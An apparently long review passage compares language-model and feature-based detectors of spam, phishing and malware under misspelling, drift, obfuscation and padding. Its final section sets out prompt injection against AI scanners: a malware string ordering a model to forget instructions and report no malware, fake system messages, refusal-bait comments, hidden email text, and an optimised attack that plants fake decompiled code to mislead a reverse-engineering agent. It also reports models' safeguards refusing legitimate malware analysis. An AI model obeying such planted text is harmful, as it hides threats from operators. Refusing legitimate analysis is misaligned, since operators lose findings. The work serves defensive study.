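Some of the models' mistakes in the main test also suggest that, if they judge a message's purpose, they do so unreliably. Llama 2 70B flagged "YES! We should all have dinner! I miss you dearly!", apparently because of its enthusiastic tone, but did not flag a message containing a Chase Bank password reset code and an urgent request to call. Performance also depended on the prompt. GPT-4's detection rate fell from 85.7% to 74.9% when the prompt included ten randomly chosen examples of spam, and rose to 96.1% when a longer prompt, also with examples, took it through a step-by-step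 analysis.

Salman and Basta contrast their results with losses of over 40% from a separate 2024 study of older classifiers, including SVMs and BERT-based models. (An SVM, or support vector machine, draws the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes.) They describe the manipulations as the same, but they did not run the older classifiers on their own 300 messages. They also did not adapt the edits to each language model, and all six models are now several generations old.

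### Repairing the text before classifying it

A filter can correct misspellings without understanding the message. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* adds two cleaning steps before ordinary classification. One corrects words within two edits of a known word, and the other splits words that have run together, turning "apayment" into "a payment". The classifier then works on an average of word vectors.

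The researchers used automated tools to misspell phishing emails until the classifier accepted them, producing text such as "acc0unt l0cked". They then cleaned the emails that had got through and classified them again. Against one tool, DeepWordBug, logistic regression (a linear classifier) caught 67 of 423 emails (15.8%) with conventional cleaning alone and 406 of 431 (94.2%) with the two extra steps. Random forests improved from 15.5% to 87.3%.

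The cleaning did not help every classifier. The SVM's rate fell from 85.1% to 77.5%, and logistic regression reached only 55.9% against another tool, TextBugger. The attacks also chose misspellings by testing them on the classifier without the cleaning steps. An attacker who could query the whole filter would keep the misspellings that survive correction. Even so, resistance to misspelling is poor evidence that a detector judges a message's purpose, because a spelling corrector can provide much of that resistance.

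Replacing whole words is a harder test. In *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026) gave the same altered emails to a logistic regression classifier based on word frequencies and to a DistilBERT classifier they had fine-tuned on phishing. DistilBERT is a small language model that represents each word in the context of those around it. The altered set had 163 phishing and 112 legitimate emails, produced by tools that changed words as well as characters.

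| Classifier | Accuracy, ordinary emails | Accuracy, altered emails | Altered phishing missed | Altered legitimate emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 64.0% | 21 of 163 | 78 of 112 |
| DistilBERT | 99.0% | 63.6% | 15 of 163 | 85 of 112 |

DistilBERT's sensitivity to context gave it no clear advantage, since the two classifiers' accuracy differed by only one email. Both still caught most of the phishing, and most of their errors were false alarms, which a test with only malicious messages, like Salman and Basta's, would have missed. Some of the loss in accuracy may not be due to the alterations, because the altered emails came from a different collection from the ordinary ones, and Ahmed and Pourmoafi did not test the same emails in their unaltered form.

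### Old training data and new spam

Salman and Basta's strongest result is about concept drift. They trained conventional classifiers and fine-tuned Mixtral on a well-known collection of text messages released in 2012, then tested them all on messages from 2020 to 2023.

| Detector | Accuracy, old messages | Accuracy, new messages | New spam caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 99.73% | 53.45% | 7.2% |
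| Random forest | 99.98% | 57.50% | 15.2% |
| Boosted trees | 99.26% | 62.50% | 26.6% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.26% | 64.20% | 29.2% |
| Fine-tuned Mixtral | not given | 90.40% | 81.1% |
| Fine-tuned Mixtral with five recent examples | not given | 96.15% | 92.8% |

The SVM scored 53.45% by letting almost everything through. It caught one new spam message in fourteen and seldom flagged a legitimate one. Some of the conventional results look unreliable. A second neural network has exactly the same figures as the convolutional one on both old and new messages, which may be a copying error. But the gap between Mixtral and all the others is too large for such an error to explain.

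This result supports the premise about purpose better than the misspelling test does, because the newer spam differs in its subjects and wording and Mixtral still recognised most of it. Part of the gap has a simpler explanation, though. Mixtral was pretrained on a vast amount of general text, much of it probably written after 2012, and some of that text may have described the newer scams. The conventional classifiers were trained only on the old messages. They also received none of the five recent examples, although so few would probably have changed a retrained SVM very little. Being able to use five examples is still an advantage for a defender who rarely has fresh labelled spam.

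Smaller language models do not seem to share it. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and BERT, both much older than Mixtral, on one collection of messages and tested them on another. After training on text messages, BERT missed 57% of the spam in a set of business emails from Enron, the former energy company. After training on the Enron emails, it caught all the spam text messages but also flagged 80% of the legitimate ones. The models had learned what spam looked like in only one collection. Tang and Li call this a data poisoning attack, although nobody had tampered with the training data.

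### Added words in a fine-tuned filter

Tang and Li also tried a version of the good-word attack on these filters, using an SVM to choose the words. For the Enron emails they used eleven words, mostly names from the company's business such as "kaminski" and "enrononline". The table shows how much spam the filters missed for each position of the added words.

| Position of the added words | GPT-2 missed | BERT missed |
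|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Start of the email | 100% | 100% |
| After the first sentence | 32.8% | 34.5% |
| After the third sentence | 10.2% | 13.1% |
| End of the email | 5.4% | 2.8% |

Tang and Li attribute the pattern to the influence of early text on how the models process the rest. But the cause may be truncation, because they limited each input to 32 tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes. Eleven unusual names break into many fragments and could take up most of that limit. Tang and Li also wrote the names into a 27-word sentence, which would use all of it. With that sentence at the start, the filters missed all the spam, probably because they received none of it. Words at the end of a long email would have been cut off, which could explain why they had so little effect.

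The 100% therefore shows a practical weakness in any filter that reads only the opening of a message, because the sender can choose what the filter reads. It doesn't measure how well a language model withstands added words when it reads the whole email. The results for words placed after the first sentence are more informative. Those words came from an SVM, yet they still got about a third of the spam past both language models, so the models had evidently learned some of the same word associations during fine-tuning.

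### Fluent phishing

An attacker can have a language model rewrite the whole email, which avoids the odd spelling that may have given away Salman and Basta's altered messages. Rewriting also tests more directly whether detectors classify emails by their purpose, because the wording changes while the request stays the same.

Conventional classifiers have had mixed results on machine-written phishing. In *Robust ML-based Detection*, GPT-4o and Llama 3 wrote the 88 test emails. With the extra cleaning steps, a small neural network on word vectors caught all of them, while logistic regression on word frequencies caught 73%. The emails may have been easy to detect. The researchers generated about 300 and discarded the unconvincing ones, many of which the models' safeguards against writing phishing had weakened. The same paper cites a study in which accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on spam written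 by ChatGPT, and another in which more than 70% of machine-written phishing evaded detection. By contrast, a detector in *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026), trained only on older phishing and legitimate mail, reached an F1 of 91% on a dataset with 333 machine-written emails aimed at particular people.

*Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) comes closer to a direct comparison. It tested Gmail's spam filter, SpamAssassin, Proofpoint and several language models on phishing emails and machine-rephrased versions of them. All of them did notably worse on the rephrased versions. Rephrasing changed the emails' wording but not their purpose, so the language models must have been relying partly on wording. Training on rephrased examples made detectors more robust, much as adversarial training did for the filters in the previous section.

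Newer models still miss many phishing emails. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, tested models from the Chinese GLM family on a public collection of emails. Before any attack, the GLM models caught 77% to 81% of the phishing, while the decision model Jev caught 62%.

Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested fluent phishing on a larger scale, with 11 models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 1,000 phishing emails around real malicious links, as well as 1,000 legitimate emails. Each model acted as an email assistant that had to decide whether to proceed with a link or block it. Litvak varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. These are the averages across all 11 models:

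| Emphasis of the system prompt | Phishing let through | Legitimate emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balanced | 30% | 30% |
| Minimal instructions | 43% | 23% |
| Helpfulness | 40% | 36% |
| Efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

All these results come from the same emails. GPT-4o-mini let through between less than 1% and 97% of the phishing, depending on the prompt. The models also differed greatly in how readily they blocked emails. Across the general prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 96.9% of phishing but blocked 70.2% of legitimate emails, while Gemini 3 Flash caught 61.5% and blocked 11.1%. An operator who compared only detection rates would therefore choose Claude, even though it blocked most legitimate emails.

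Litvak left out slower reasoning models as too expensive for sorting email, but they might do better. Neither Litvak nor Li and colleagues ran a conventional filter on the same emails, so their results show that language models have trouble with fluent phishing but don't show whether conventional filters have less trouble with it.

### When the text gives nothing away

Suppose a bank emails its customers that a new statement is ready, with a link to the login page. An attacker can, with almost no effort, copy the email word for word and change only the address behind the link. Any detector that reads only the visible wording must give both emails the same verdict, however well it understands language. The attacker still wants the password, as the argument from meaning assumes, but the wording no longer shows it.

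The remaining evidence is where the message came from and where its links lead. *AURA* (2026) criticises earlier detectors for using only an email's text and ignoring the structure of its links. The cleaning procedure in *Robust ML-based Detection* replaces every web address with the word "link", so its classifiers cannot tell the bank's email from the copy. The recipient's circumstances also matter. An email about a new statement is suspicious if the recipient has no account at that bank, but *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026) points out that current language-model detectors lack this kind of information about the user.

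Litvak told models to use some of this evidence by checking whether the sender's domain matched the link's. This improved the results greatly. GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of phishing and blocked only 3.8% of legitimate emails, and GPT-5.2 caught 93.4% and blocked 2.0%. But the domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate emails, which made the rule unusually reliable. Real mail often links to other domains, for example when a colleague shares a document or sends a meeting invitation. On 100 extra legitimate emails like these, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89%.

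The rule is also easy to defeat. An attacker can register a domain and use it for both the sender's address and the link, as in 73 of the phishing emails. GPT-4o-mini caught only 30.1% of these when it used the matching rule. Litvak examined longer answers in which models had let such emails through, and 98% were consistent with treating the match as a sign of legitimacy. The models had followed the instruction correctly, but the attacker controlled both the address and the link. A prompt that warned about this trick recovered some of the loss, but on ten especially difficult emails, most attacks still succeeded against the best combination of model and prompt.

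Litvak concludes that models probably need tools that check facts outside the email, such as how old the domain is, whether threat-intelligence services have reported it, and what the linked page does when opened in a sandbox. An attacker can register a new matching domain in minutes but has to pay more for one that is already five years old. This evidence does not particularly favour language models, because a domain's age is a number that a feature-based detector can use just as easily.

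## Whether the advantage extends to program code

The argument from meaning is harder to apply to malware than to spam. A phishing email has to make its request in words the victim can follow, but a program only has to run. Its author can scramble the code until no analyst can easily tell what it does, and it will still run. A language model has to infer the program's purpose from its operations, usually using an imperfect reconstruction of the source code.

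### What there is to read

Compilers translate source code into machine instructions and normally discard the comments and most of the names. A disassembler lists those instructions, while a decompiler such as Ghidra tries to rebuild C code from them. A function named "steal_passwords" in the source might appear as "FUN_00401a30" in the rebuilt code. The output is also long. In *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, one 187 KB backdoor became about 2.5 MB of text. The researchers could use only about 240 of their 428 older malware samples, because the rest often exceeded the models' input limits.

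Programs that behave the same way can also have very different text. Karbab's disguised loop, described earlier, has different registers and individual instructions but the same structure as the original. An obfuscator, a tool that makes code hard to follow, can change the structure as well. Both fragments below hide 100 bytes of text by combining each byte with the constant 0x5A using exclusive or (written ^). Repeating the operation restores the text.

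```
for (i = 0; i < 100; i++)
    buf[i] = buf[i] ^ 0x5A;
```

```
state = 2;
while (state != 0) {
    switch (state) {
    case 1: buf[i] = (buf[i] | 0x5A) - (buf[i] & 0x5A);
            i = i + 1; state = 3; break;
    case 2: i = 0; state = 3; break;
    case 3: state = (i < 100) ? 1 : 0; break;
    }
}
```

The second fragment uses two common techniques. Control-flow flattening breaks the loop into numbered steps, with a variable, "state", that determines which step comes next. Instruction substitution replaces the exclusive or with a subtraction that always gives the same result. A reader can still work out that the fragments are equivalent, but only by tracing "state" from step to step.

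Packers compress or encrypt a program and attach a small routine that restores it in memory when it runs, so static tools find only the routine and a block of apparently random data. Virtualising protectors such as VMProtect and Themida translate the program into a custom instruction set and include an interpreter for it. A language model cannot analyse the original code if its input doesn't contain it, however well the model understands code.

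### How AsmRAG reaches a verdict

The best evidence that a language model can see through rewritten code comes from AsmRAG, the function-matching system introduced earlier, which Karbab published in April 2026. It reaches a verdict in five steps:

1. Ghidra disassembles the program and separates its functions. AsmRAG replaces absolute memory addresses with a placeholder, since they vary between builds, but keeps register names and constants.
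2. Qwen3-Embedding, a model with 8 billion parameters, computes an embedding for each function.
3. AsmRAG discards any function whose similarity to a standard library function exceeds 0.95. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so 1 means that they point in the same direction.
4. For each remaining function, AsmRAG finds the most similar known functions. It adds up the similarities of the malicious ones and divides by the total for all of them. If the result exceeds 0.70, it flags the function.
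5. If it has flagged more than 15% of the remaining functions, it labels the program malicious.

Suppose a function has three malicious neighbours, with similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, and one harmless neighbour at 0.60. Its score is 2.70 ÷ 3.30, or 0.82, so AsmRAG flags it. If the program has 120 functions left after filtering and AsmRAG flags 30 of them, the flagged share is 25% and the verdict is "malicious".

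The padding problem noted earlier applies here too. If an attacker adds 100 harmless functions that the library filter does not recognise, the 30 functions that match known malware make up only 13.6% of the new total of 220. This is below the 15% threshold, so the verdict changes to "benign". Karbab writes that AsmRAG detects malicious programs made up of 90% benign code. Under the 15% rule, it could do so only if the filter first removed much of that code. Karbab does not report a padding test.

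A second language model then explains the verdict by comparing one flagged function with its closest match, but it does not affect the verdict. On a test set from a collection of 40,814 Windows programs, AsmRAG reached an F1 of 96.0%, compared with 93.0% for boosted trees trained on EMBER features.

### The same malware, compiled differently

Karbab also tested how well each detector recognises malware after recompilation, using source code from five malware families, including the banking trojans Zeus and Carberp. Karbab compiled each family into 30 programs with two compilers and five optimisation settings. At the lowest setting, -O0, a compiler translates the source fairly literally. At -O3, it reorders instructions, copies small functions into the places that call them, and replaces loops with repeated blocks of code.

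For each of the five compiler settings, Karbab removed the programs compiled at that setting from AsmRAG's library and the trees' training data, kept those compiled at the other four, and tested both detectors on the removed programs.

| Setting held out | F1, EMBER features | F1, AsmRAG |
|---|---|---|
| -O0 (no optimisation) | 93.2 | 96.8 |
| -O1 | 88.5 | 96.2 |
| -O2 | 82.1 | 95.1 |
| -O3 (most aggressive) | 76.4 | 94.0 |
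| -Os (smallest file) | 78.9 | 94.5 |

According to Karbab, optimisation changes whole-file statistics such as byte counts and the randomness of each section, while the embeddings still reflect what each function does. Karbab also describes a file from the Ramnit family with swapped registers and inserted dead code. The trees gave it a score of 0.42 and classified it as benign, while AsmRAG flagged 98% of its functions.

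However, the recompilation test probably favoured AsmRAG. For every test program, the library still contained other builds of the same malware, and a nearest-neighbour search can use a single close match. The trees were trained on those builds too, but Karbab's settings required each final group in a tree to contain at least 1,000 training files. Only about 120 of the training files were recompiled programs, so the trees could learn very little that was specific to them. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the difference between searching for a match and fitting trees. Running a nearest-neighbour search on EMBER's measurements would help show how much.

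The F1 scores are also hard to interpret because the test set, as described, contains only malware, with about 30 programs per setting if they were evenly divided. Without benign files there can be no false alarms, so F1 depends only on the share of malware detected. On this reading, the trees detected 87% of the malware at -O0 and 62% at -O3, while AsmRAG detected 94% and 89%.

A compiler also does not adapt to the detector. An attacker could build the malware in hundreds of ways and submit the version with the lowest score, or split and merge functions until few of them resembled anything in the library. Karbab did not test such an attacker.

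### Malware that appears later

To measure concept drift, Karbab built AsmRAG's library from programs first seen before June 2022 and tested on programs from June 2023 to December 2024. Between the earliest and latest quarters of this test set, F1 fell by 4.3 points for the trees (from 94.8 to 90.5) and by 1.7 points for AsmRAG (from 96.8 to 95.1).

Karbab's explanation is that new variants reuse old malicious functions. This is plausible, but such reuse is especially likely in this dataset. All the malware belongs to 17 families, so the later files are new members of families already represented in AsmRAG's library. Several of the largest families, including Neshta, Ramnit and Virlock, are viruses that infect other programs. The host program differs from file to file, which changes EMBER's whole-file measurements, while much of the virus's own code recurs. Karbab acknowledges that AsmRAG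 would have difficulty detecting malware written from scratch that shares no logic with its library.

Basciano and colleagues found less of an advantage for embeddings. They gave a language model a text summary of each program's headers, imports, capabilities and strings, together with up to 16 decompiled functions, and trained a classifier on the resulting embedding. They also fitted a simple linear classifier to the facts in the summary, without a language model. Over nine months of newer malware, the embedding classifier detected about 91% on average and the simple one 89%, and neither showed a clear decline.

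The order reversed on malware from early 2017, which came from a different collection and was more than two years older than the training malware. The simple classifier detected 66.5% of it and the embedding classifier 51.9%. Some of that lead comes from a looser threshold, since the simple classifier also flagged more benign files (1.9% against 1.1%). The two classifiers' ranking scores, which do not depend on a threshold, were almost equal at 0.950 and 0.947.

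The decompiled code seems to have added little to the embedding classifier. In development tests, adding it to the summary raised the ranking score by only about 0.01, which could have been chance. The decompiled functions alone did about as well, so code carries useful evidence, but much of that evidence is apparently also in imports and strings, which are far easier to extract.

### Packed and padded programs

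Karbab excluded packed programs so that the detectors would not simply learn to recognise packers. This makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out one of the easiest ways to hide code. Karbab expects generic unpacking tools to handle ordinary packers, but says that AsmRAG fails on programs protected with VMProtect or Themida.

Packed malware can still be detected, though. Basciano and colleagues included packed files in their tests, and their best system, which combines the embedding classifier with answers to 32 questions about specific behaviours, detected 57.6% of the packed malware from 2017 and 54.8% of all the malware from that year. The system can detect packed malware without reading the hidden code because the summary also records the randomness of each section, the number of imports and any packer that the tools recognise. EMBER's features capture similar evidence. Legitimate companies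 also pack their software, so relying on this evidence could cause false positives, but Basciano and colleagues do not give a separate false-positive rate for packed files.

They also tested padding by adding harmless import lines and strings to the text that the model receives. The embedding classifier detected 88.3% of 111 malicious files without padding, 64.0% when padding made up 5% of the text, and 50.5% when it made up 25%. The researchers edited the text and not the programs, but malware authors can easily add strings and imports to a real file. The padding was not chosen to fool this classifier, so an adaptive attacker might reduce detection further. This is essentially the good-word attack on spam filters, and using embeddings does not prevent it.

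### Prompted models on ordinary code

Since AsmRAG's embedding model does not follow instructions, its results are weak evidence about an analyser that reads code and answers a prompt. Prompted models can perform poorly even on code that nobody obfuscated for the test.

*A Decompilation-Driven Framework* compared four prompted language models with boosted trees trained on static features. On programs from 2017, the trees were 98.5% accurate, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 80.1% accurate, and the other three models scored between 48% and 62%. The researchers then tested Gemini and the trees on 120 malicious programs from 2025 and 28 benign ones, mostly drivers and system tools chosen because they resemble malware. With prompting alone, Gemini caught 71 of the malicious programs. Fine-tuning it on 200 of the smallest older programs raised this to 101. The trees, also trained on older files, caught 106.

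The paper concludes that the trees were more brittle because their accuracy fell to about 74%, while fine-tuned Gemini reached 83.2%. But the published figures for the trees are inconsistent. The listed counts show four false alarms among the 28 benign files, which would make their accuracy 87.8%. The 74% figure fits only if the trees flagged 24 of the 28 and cleared four, so these two numbers were probably swapped in either the listed counts or the accuracy calculation. If the listed counts are right, the trees were more accurate than the fine-tuned model on both new and old files.

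### Prompted models on obfuscated code

*Digital Camouflage* (Böke and Torka, 2025) directly tested compiler-level obfuscation on 40 C functions, of which 20 had a known vulnerability and 20 were labelled safe. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, so the study did not test malware detection, but it did require the models to follow what code does.

The researchers converted each function to LLVM IR, a readable form between source code and machine instructions. They then obfuscated it with flattening, instruction substitution, branches that never run, and extra jumps that split blocks of code. Each model classified every function three times in separate chats, and the majority answer counted. The table shows the results out of 20 for each group.

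| Model | Vulnerable functions caught, before → after | Safe functions flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17 → 16 | 5 → 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 → 16 | 8 → 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 → 18 | 8 → 14 |

In Böke and Torka's results, obfuscation led all three models to flag most of the safe functions as vulnerable. The models still caught most of the vulnerable functions, and Claude caught more than before. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 80% to 52.5%, about what guessing would achieve. These results contradict Böke and Torka's own statement that obfuscation made the models mistake vulnerable functions for safe ones.

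If a malware analyser behaved the same way, obfuscation would not help malware get past it, but the analyser would flag too much legitimate software to be usable. The evidence is thin because the study tested only 40 functions, on models that are now several generations old. The researchers also showed the models the original C source before the LLVM IR, which should have made the task easier. They did not run a feature-based detector on the same functions.

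### Why obfuscation is poor evidence of malware

Treating obfuscated code as suspicious would cause many false alarms on Android, where developers routinely obfuscate their apps to protect them from copying. *Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps* (Ferrari, Alecci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could recognise obfuscation. For each app, a model judged a random sample of classes, the units that Android code is divided into. The best set-up counted an app as obfuscated if the model flagged more than 10% of the sample.

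An analysis using GPT-5-mini classed 72% of 1,000 randomly chosen Google Play apps as obfuscated. Errors found in a manual check of 88 of the apps suggest the true share is nearer 60%. Much of this obfuscation takes developers no special effort, because Android Studio, the standard tool for building Android apps, includes an obfuscator called R8.

The models recognised some techniques much more easily than others. Ferrari and colleagues took ten open-source apps and made ten altered versions of each. When asked to name the technique, all six models identified renamed classes every time, but none correctly identified reflection, in which a program looks up which function to call as it runs, more than a third of the time. Renaming leaves meaningless names throughout the code, whereas reflection may change only a few instructions in a class. Recognising reflection matters more for malware analysis,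 because reflection can hide a call to a sensitive function, while renaming leaves Android's own function names readable.

Results also depended heavily on the prompt and the model. When the prompt listed the techniques to look for, GPT-5-mini flagged every altered app and none of the ten originals. With a minimal prompt and the same 10% cut-off, the difference between the share of altered apps flagged and the share of originals flagged fell from 1.00 to 0.71. DeepSeek-R1 32B, a smaller open model, labelled nearly every app as obfuscated in most set-ups.

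### Measurements as a prompt

The PE2Prompt system avoids the problem of reading code by prompting a model with EMBER features, the measurements a feature-based detector uses. Basciano and colleagues report that it achieved only 49% to 73% accuracy. Boosted trees usually exceed 90% on these features.

The models probably struggle because most of the features are numbers with no obvious meaning. A language model's training may have covered what GetTickCount does, but it is unlikely to have covered how often a given byte value occurs in malware compared with ordinary programs. Decision trees learn thresholds for these numbers from thousands of labelled files. The models in the LAMLAD study did much better with Android feature lists, but those lists contained names of permissions and system calls.

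### Which changes each approach withstands

Function embeddings are most robust when an attacker rewrites code but leaves each function recognisable, as in many new builds and variants of known malware. In these cases AsmRAG has a real advantage over EMBER's trees, though it is probably overstated. The certified feature detectors described earlier do not clearly remove this advantage, because their guarantees assume that some measurements are hard to reduce without the source code, and malware authors usually have the source code.

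Packing shifts the advantage to feature-based detectors, because it removes the functions that AsmRAG needs but leaves traces in the whole-file measurements. Both approaches are vulnerable to harmless additions. Monotone scoring can protect a feature-based detector from them, but AsmRAG's final percentage lacks this protection.

There is no good evidence that understanding code makes prompted models more robust than feature-based detectors. No experiment covered here ran both on the same obfuscated malware. Obfuscation may cause prompted models to flag harmless software more often than it causes them to miss malware.

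## Instructions hidden in files and messages

EMBER's trees can't follow instructions hidden in a file, because they never receive the wording of its text. A prompted language model receives that wording through the same channel as its task. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the operator's prompt gives the model the role of malware analyst and the suspect file follows directly after it. The model receives both as one continuous text, with no dependable way to tell where the operator's instructions end and the attacker's file begins.

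An attacker can therefore write instructions into the file that the model may follow. This is called prompt injection. Cohen compares it to SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. With a language model, they can label the file as data, but the label only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the file.

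A spammer who pads a message with good words usually needs dozens of them, because each one shifts the score only slightly. An injected instruction that works could overturn the whole verdict in one sentence, however much evidence of harm the model has received, and the attacker can write it without knowing any features, weights or thresholds. The weakness is hard to separate from the analyser's usefulness, since a model that could not follow instructions could not carry out the analyst's request either. This weakness affects prompted models and agents, which can also take harmful actions, but hardly applies to embedding systems such as AsmRAG.

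### How the text reaches the model

Attackers who distribute malware as a script can put instructions for the language model in a comment. The computer skips the comment when it runs the script, but a scanner that reads the file from the top will pass the comment to the model.

Compiled programs are harder to use this way, because compilers discard comments and usually drop unused variables. Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026), in *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, avoided this problem by making the program depend on the text. Their demonstration program prints "Hello, World!" after checking that a long string is at least as long as an empty one. The check always passes, so it doesn't change what the program does, but the compiler keeps the string because the check refers to it. When Ghidra decompiles the program, the string appears in the rebuilt code, which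 the software connecting Ghidra to the model passes on.

Ghidra cuts strings off at 2,048 characters, which limits how much text an attacker can plant in one place. Crawford and colleagues expect a human analyst would easily notice such a long string with no real purpose, so the method is useful mainly against automated analysis.

An email's sender can hide text by setting it in a font of size zero or in nearly the same colour as the background. The recipient doesn't see this text, but a filter that reads the email's source code receives it.

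### Malware with text for AI analysers

The first publicly documented case is a Windows program, named Skynet by its author, that an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal in early June 2025. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes it as half-finished. The program looks for signs of a sandbox and collects files such as private keys, but it prints them on the screen instead of sending them to anyone. One of its strings contains an order to forget all earlier instructions, act as a calculator and reply that there is no malware. When Check Point's researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, both models ignored the order and continued their analysis.

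The Stack got a different result when it sent the string on its own to consumer chatbots. ChatGPT 4o and Perplexity's Sonar gave the reply that Skynet's author wanted, while Claude declined. This is weak evidence about malware analysis, because the chatbots had no analysis task and received the string as a user request. The Stack also reports that the string consistently failed in production systems with basic checks.

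A more elaborate attempt appeared a year later in a Mac backdoor, described in SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026). The backdoor gives its operator remote control and can steal browser data and stored passwords. SentinelLABS links it with high confidence to a group of malware aligned with North Korea. It contains 38 fake system messages about expired access tokens, exhausted memory, a full disk and repeated failures. The messages imitate the markers that an analysis system might place around untrusted data, so a model could mistake them for messages from the system itself. They are apparently meant to make the model abandon, shorten or refuse the analysis.

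SentinelLABS reports no test of whether the messages work. Conventional scanners don't follow instructions hidden in a file, but that didn't help them detect this program. It had been on VirusTotal since 22 May, and about a month later none of the static engines there detected it.

The Hades packages, also from June 2026, use a different trick. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes malicious packages on PyPI, the public repository of Python software, that steal passwords and access keys from developers. Their payload is a JavaScript file that opens with a long comment. The comment contains fake system instructions and a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*. If the model refuses to continue, it never reports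 the malicious code further down, so the attacker doesn't need it to call the file safe.

Socket expects this to disrupt weakly designed AI scanners, but not YARA rules, string extraction or behavioural rules. It gives no test results. Cohen, a researcher at the software company JFrog, did test a sample from the wider Shai-Hulud campaign, to which Hades belongs, with the same kind of opening text:

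| Model and access | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude, in every mode tested | Safeguards blocked the analysis |
| Gemini, through the programming interface | Safeguards blocked the analysis |
| Gemini, in the chatbot | Caught the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen | Reported both the planted text and the hidden payload |

In the blocked cases, the models had often started to describe the suspicious code before a separate safety layer replaced the answer with a refusal. The models had therefore detected the malware, but the operator would not have received their findings. These results come from a single file, and Cohen expects them to change as companies adjust their safeguards. Tom's Hardware mentions one user whose chat was paused when they tried to scan a Hades file with Anthropic's Fable, but rightly treats this as an anecdote.

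A refusal counts at most towards the soft attack success rate, because the model has not called the file benign. It becomes a strict success only if the surrounding software treats a missing answer as a clean result. An operator can avoid that by sending refused files to another detector or to a person.

ESET found the refusal trick in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. One of the script's comments was a request for guidance on building a nuclear weapon. ESET also lists a JavaScript package that repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently so that a model would hit its input limit before reaching the malicious part. In another case, the planted text was an instruction to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean.

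Apart from Cohen's test and the anecdote about Fable, none of these reports shows that the planted text affected an analyser. That may be partly because security companies write about malware they have found, and an attack that got past every scanner might never be reported.

### Hidden text in phishing emails

By September 2025, phishers had tried giving AI scanners direct instructions. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice with a hidden section containing irrelevant comments in several languages and an instruction to classify the email as benign.

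Such orders seem to be rare. Bertiger and Wescott of the email-security company Sublime Security wrote in May 2026 that familiar orders to ignore previous instructions make up less than 1% of the prompt injection they see. Most of the hidden text is harmless filler. A fake cloud-storage notice contained the small print of an Adidas newsletter, and a fake healthcare announcement contained a passage from a romance novel. Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, but the filler gives the model no instruction. Adding it is a good-word attack, which can mislead a feature-based filter in the same way.

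Sublime's product caught both emails, and Wescott told IT Brew of the tactic, "We did not see it work". But according to the OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, the security company Barracuda counted over a million phishing emails with hidden harmless text, and AI defences failed to detect them effectively. The count doesn't show how many emails got through because of the hidden text.

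Microsoft (2026) searched for emails containing Unicode tag characters, which most programs do not display and which AI-security researchers had used to hide instructions from human readers. The search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Nearly all came from a phishing campaign offering business loans, but the messages that Microsoft examined contained no instructions for an AI. The senders had used an ordinary spam trick, putting a single invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that filters looking for the word would not find it. Checks that did not depend on spotting these characters, such as sender reputation and conventional phishing classifiers, still caught over 99% of the messages.

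*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a campaign that came closer to real prompt injection. The emails contained a fake document-sharing notice. Below it was text that imitated a browser's record of its open tabs, followed by first-person sentences written as though an AI assistant were describing how it used that record. Scholten and Filar think the aim was to make the analyser adopt these sentences as its own reasoning and overlook the phishing link. Sublime's analyser flagged the emails as malicious, and the hidden text was one of the main signals. However, this is Sublime's account of its own product, and it doesn't include a miss rate.

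Cyber Security News reported another phishing email that imitated a Gmail notice and contained hidden prompts meant to make AI tools reason at length about irrelevant things. This could slow the analyser down even if the verdict stayed the same.

### Misleading a reverse-engineering agent

The malware authors above mostly seem to have guessed what might work, but Crawford and colleagues searched for it systematically. They attacked an agent that uses Ghidra to decompile a program and then explains what the program does. The agent ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

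The planted string imitates part of the agent's working record. It contains a fake request to decompile the program again, followed by the decompiled code of a different program. The surrounding text presents the real decompilation as faulty and the planted one as correct. If the attack succeeds, the agent describes the planted program. In the demonstration, it reported that the "Hello, World!" program printed the first ten Fibonacci numbers. In another test, the program looked for a file and created it if it was missing, but the agent reported that the program added two numbers.

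The search for effective sentences works like selective breeding. It starts with a list of candidate pairs, one sentence or short passage to go before the fake code and one to go after it. A language model generates its answer one token at a time, giving each possible next token a probability, so the search can score a pair by how probable it makes the desired false answer:

score = log P(t₁ | C) + log P(t₂ | C, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | C, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

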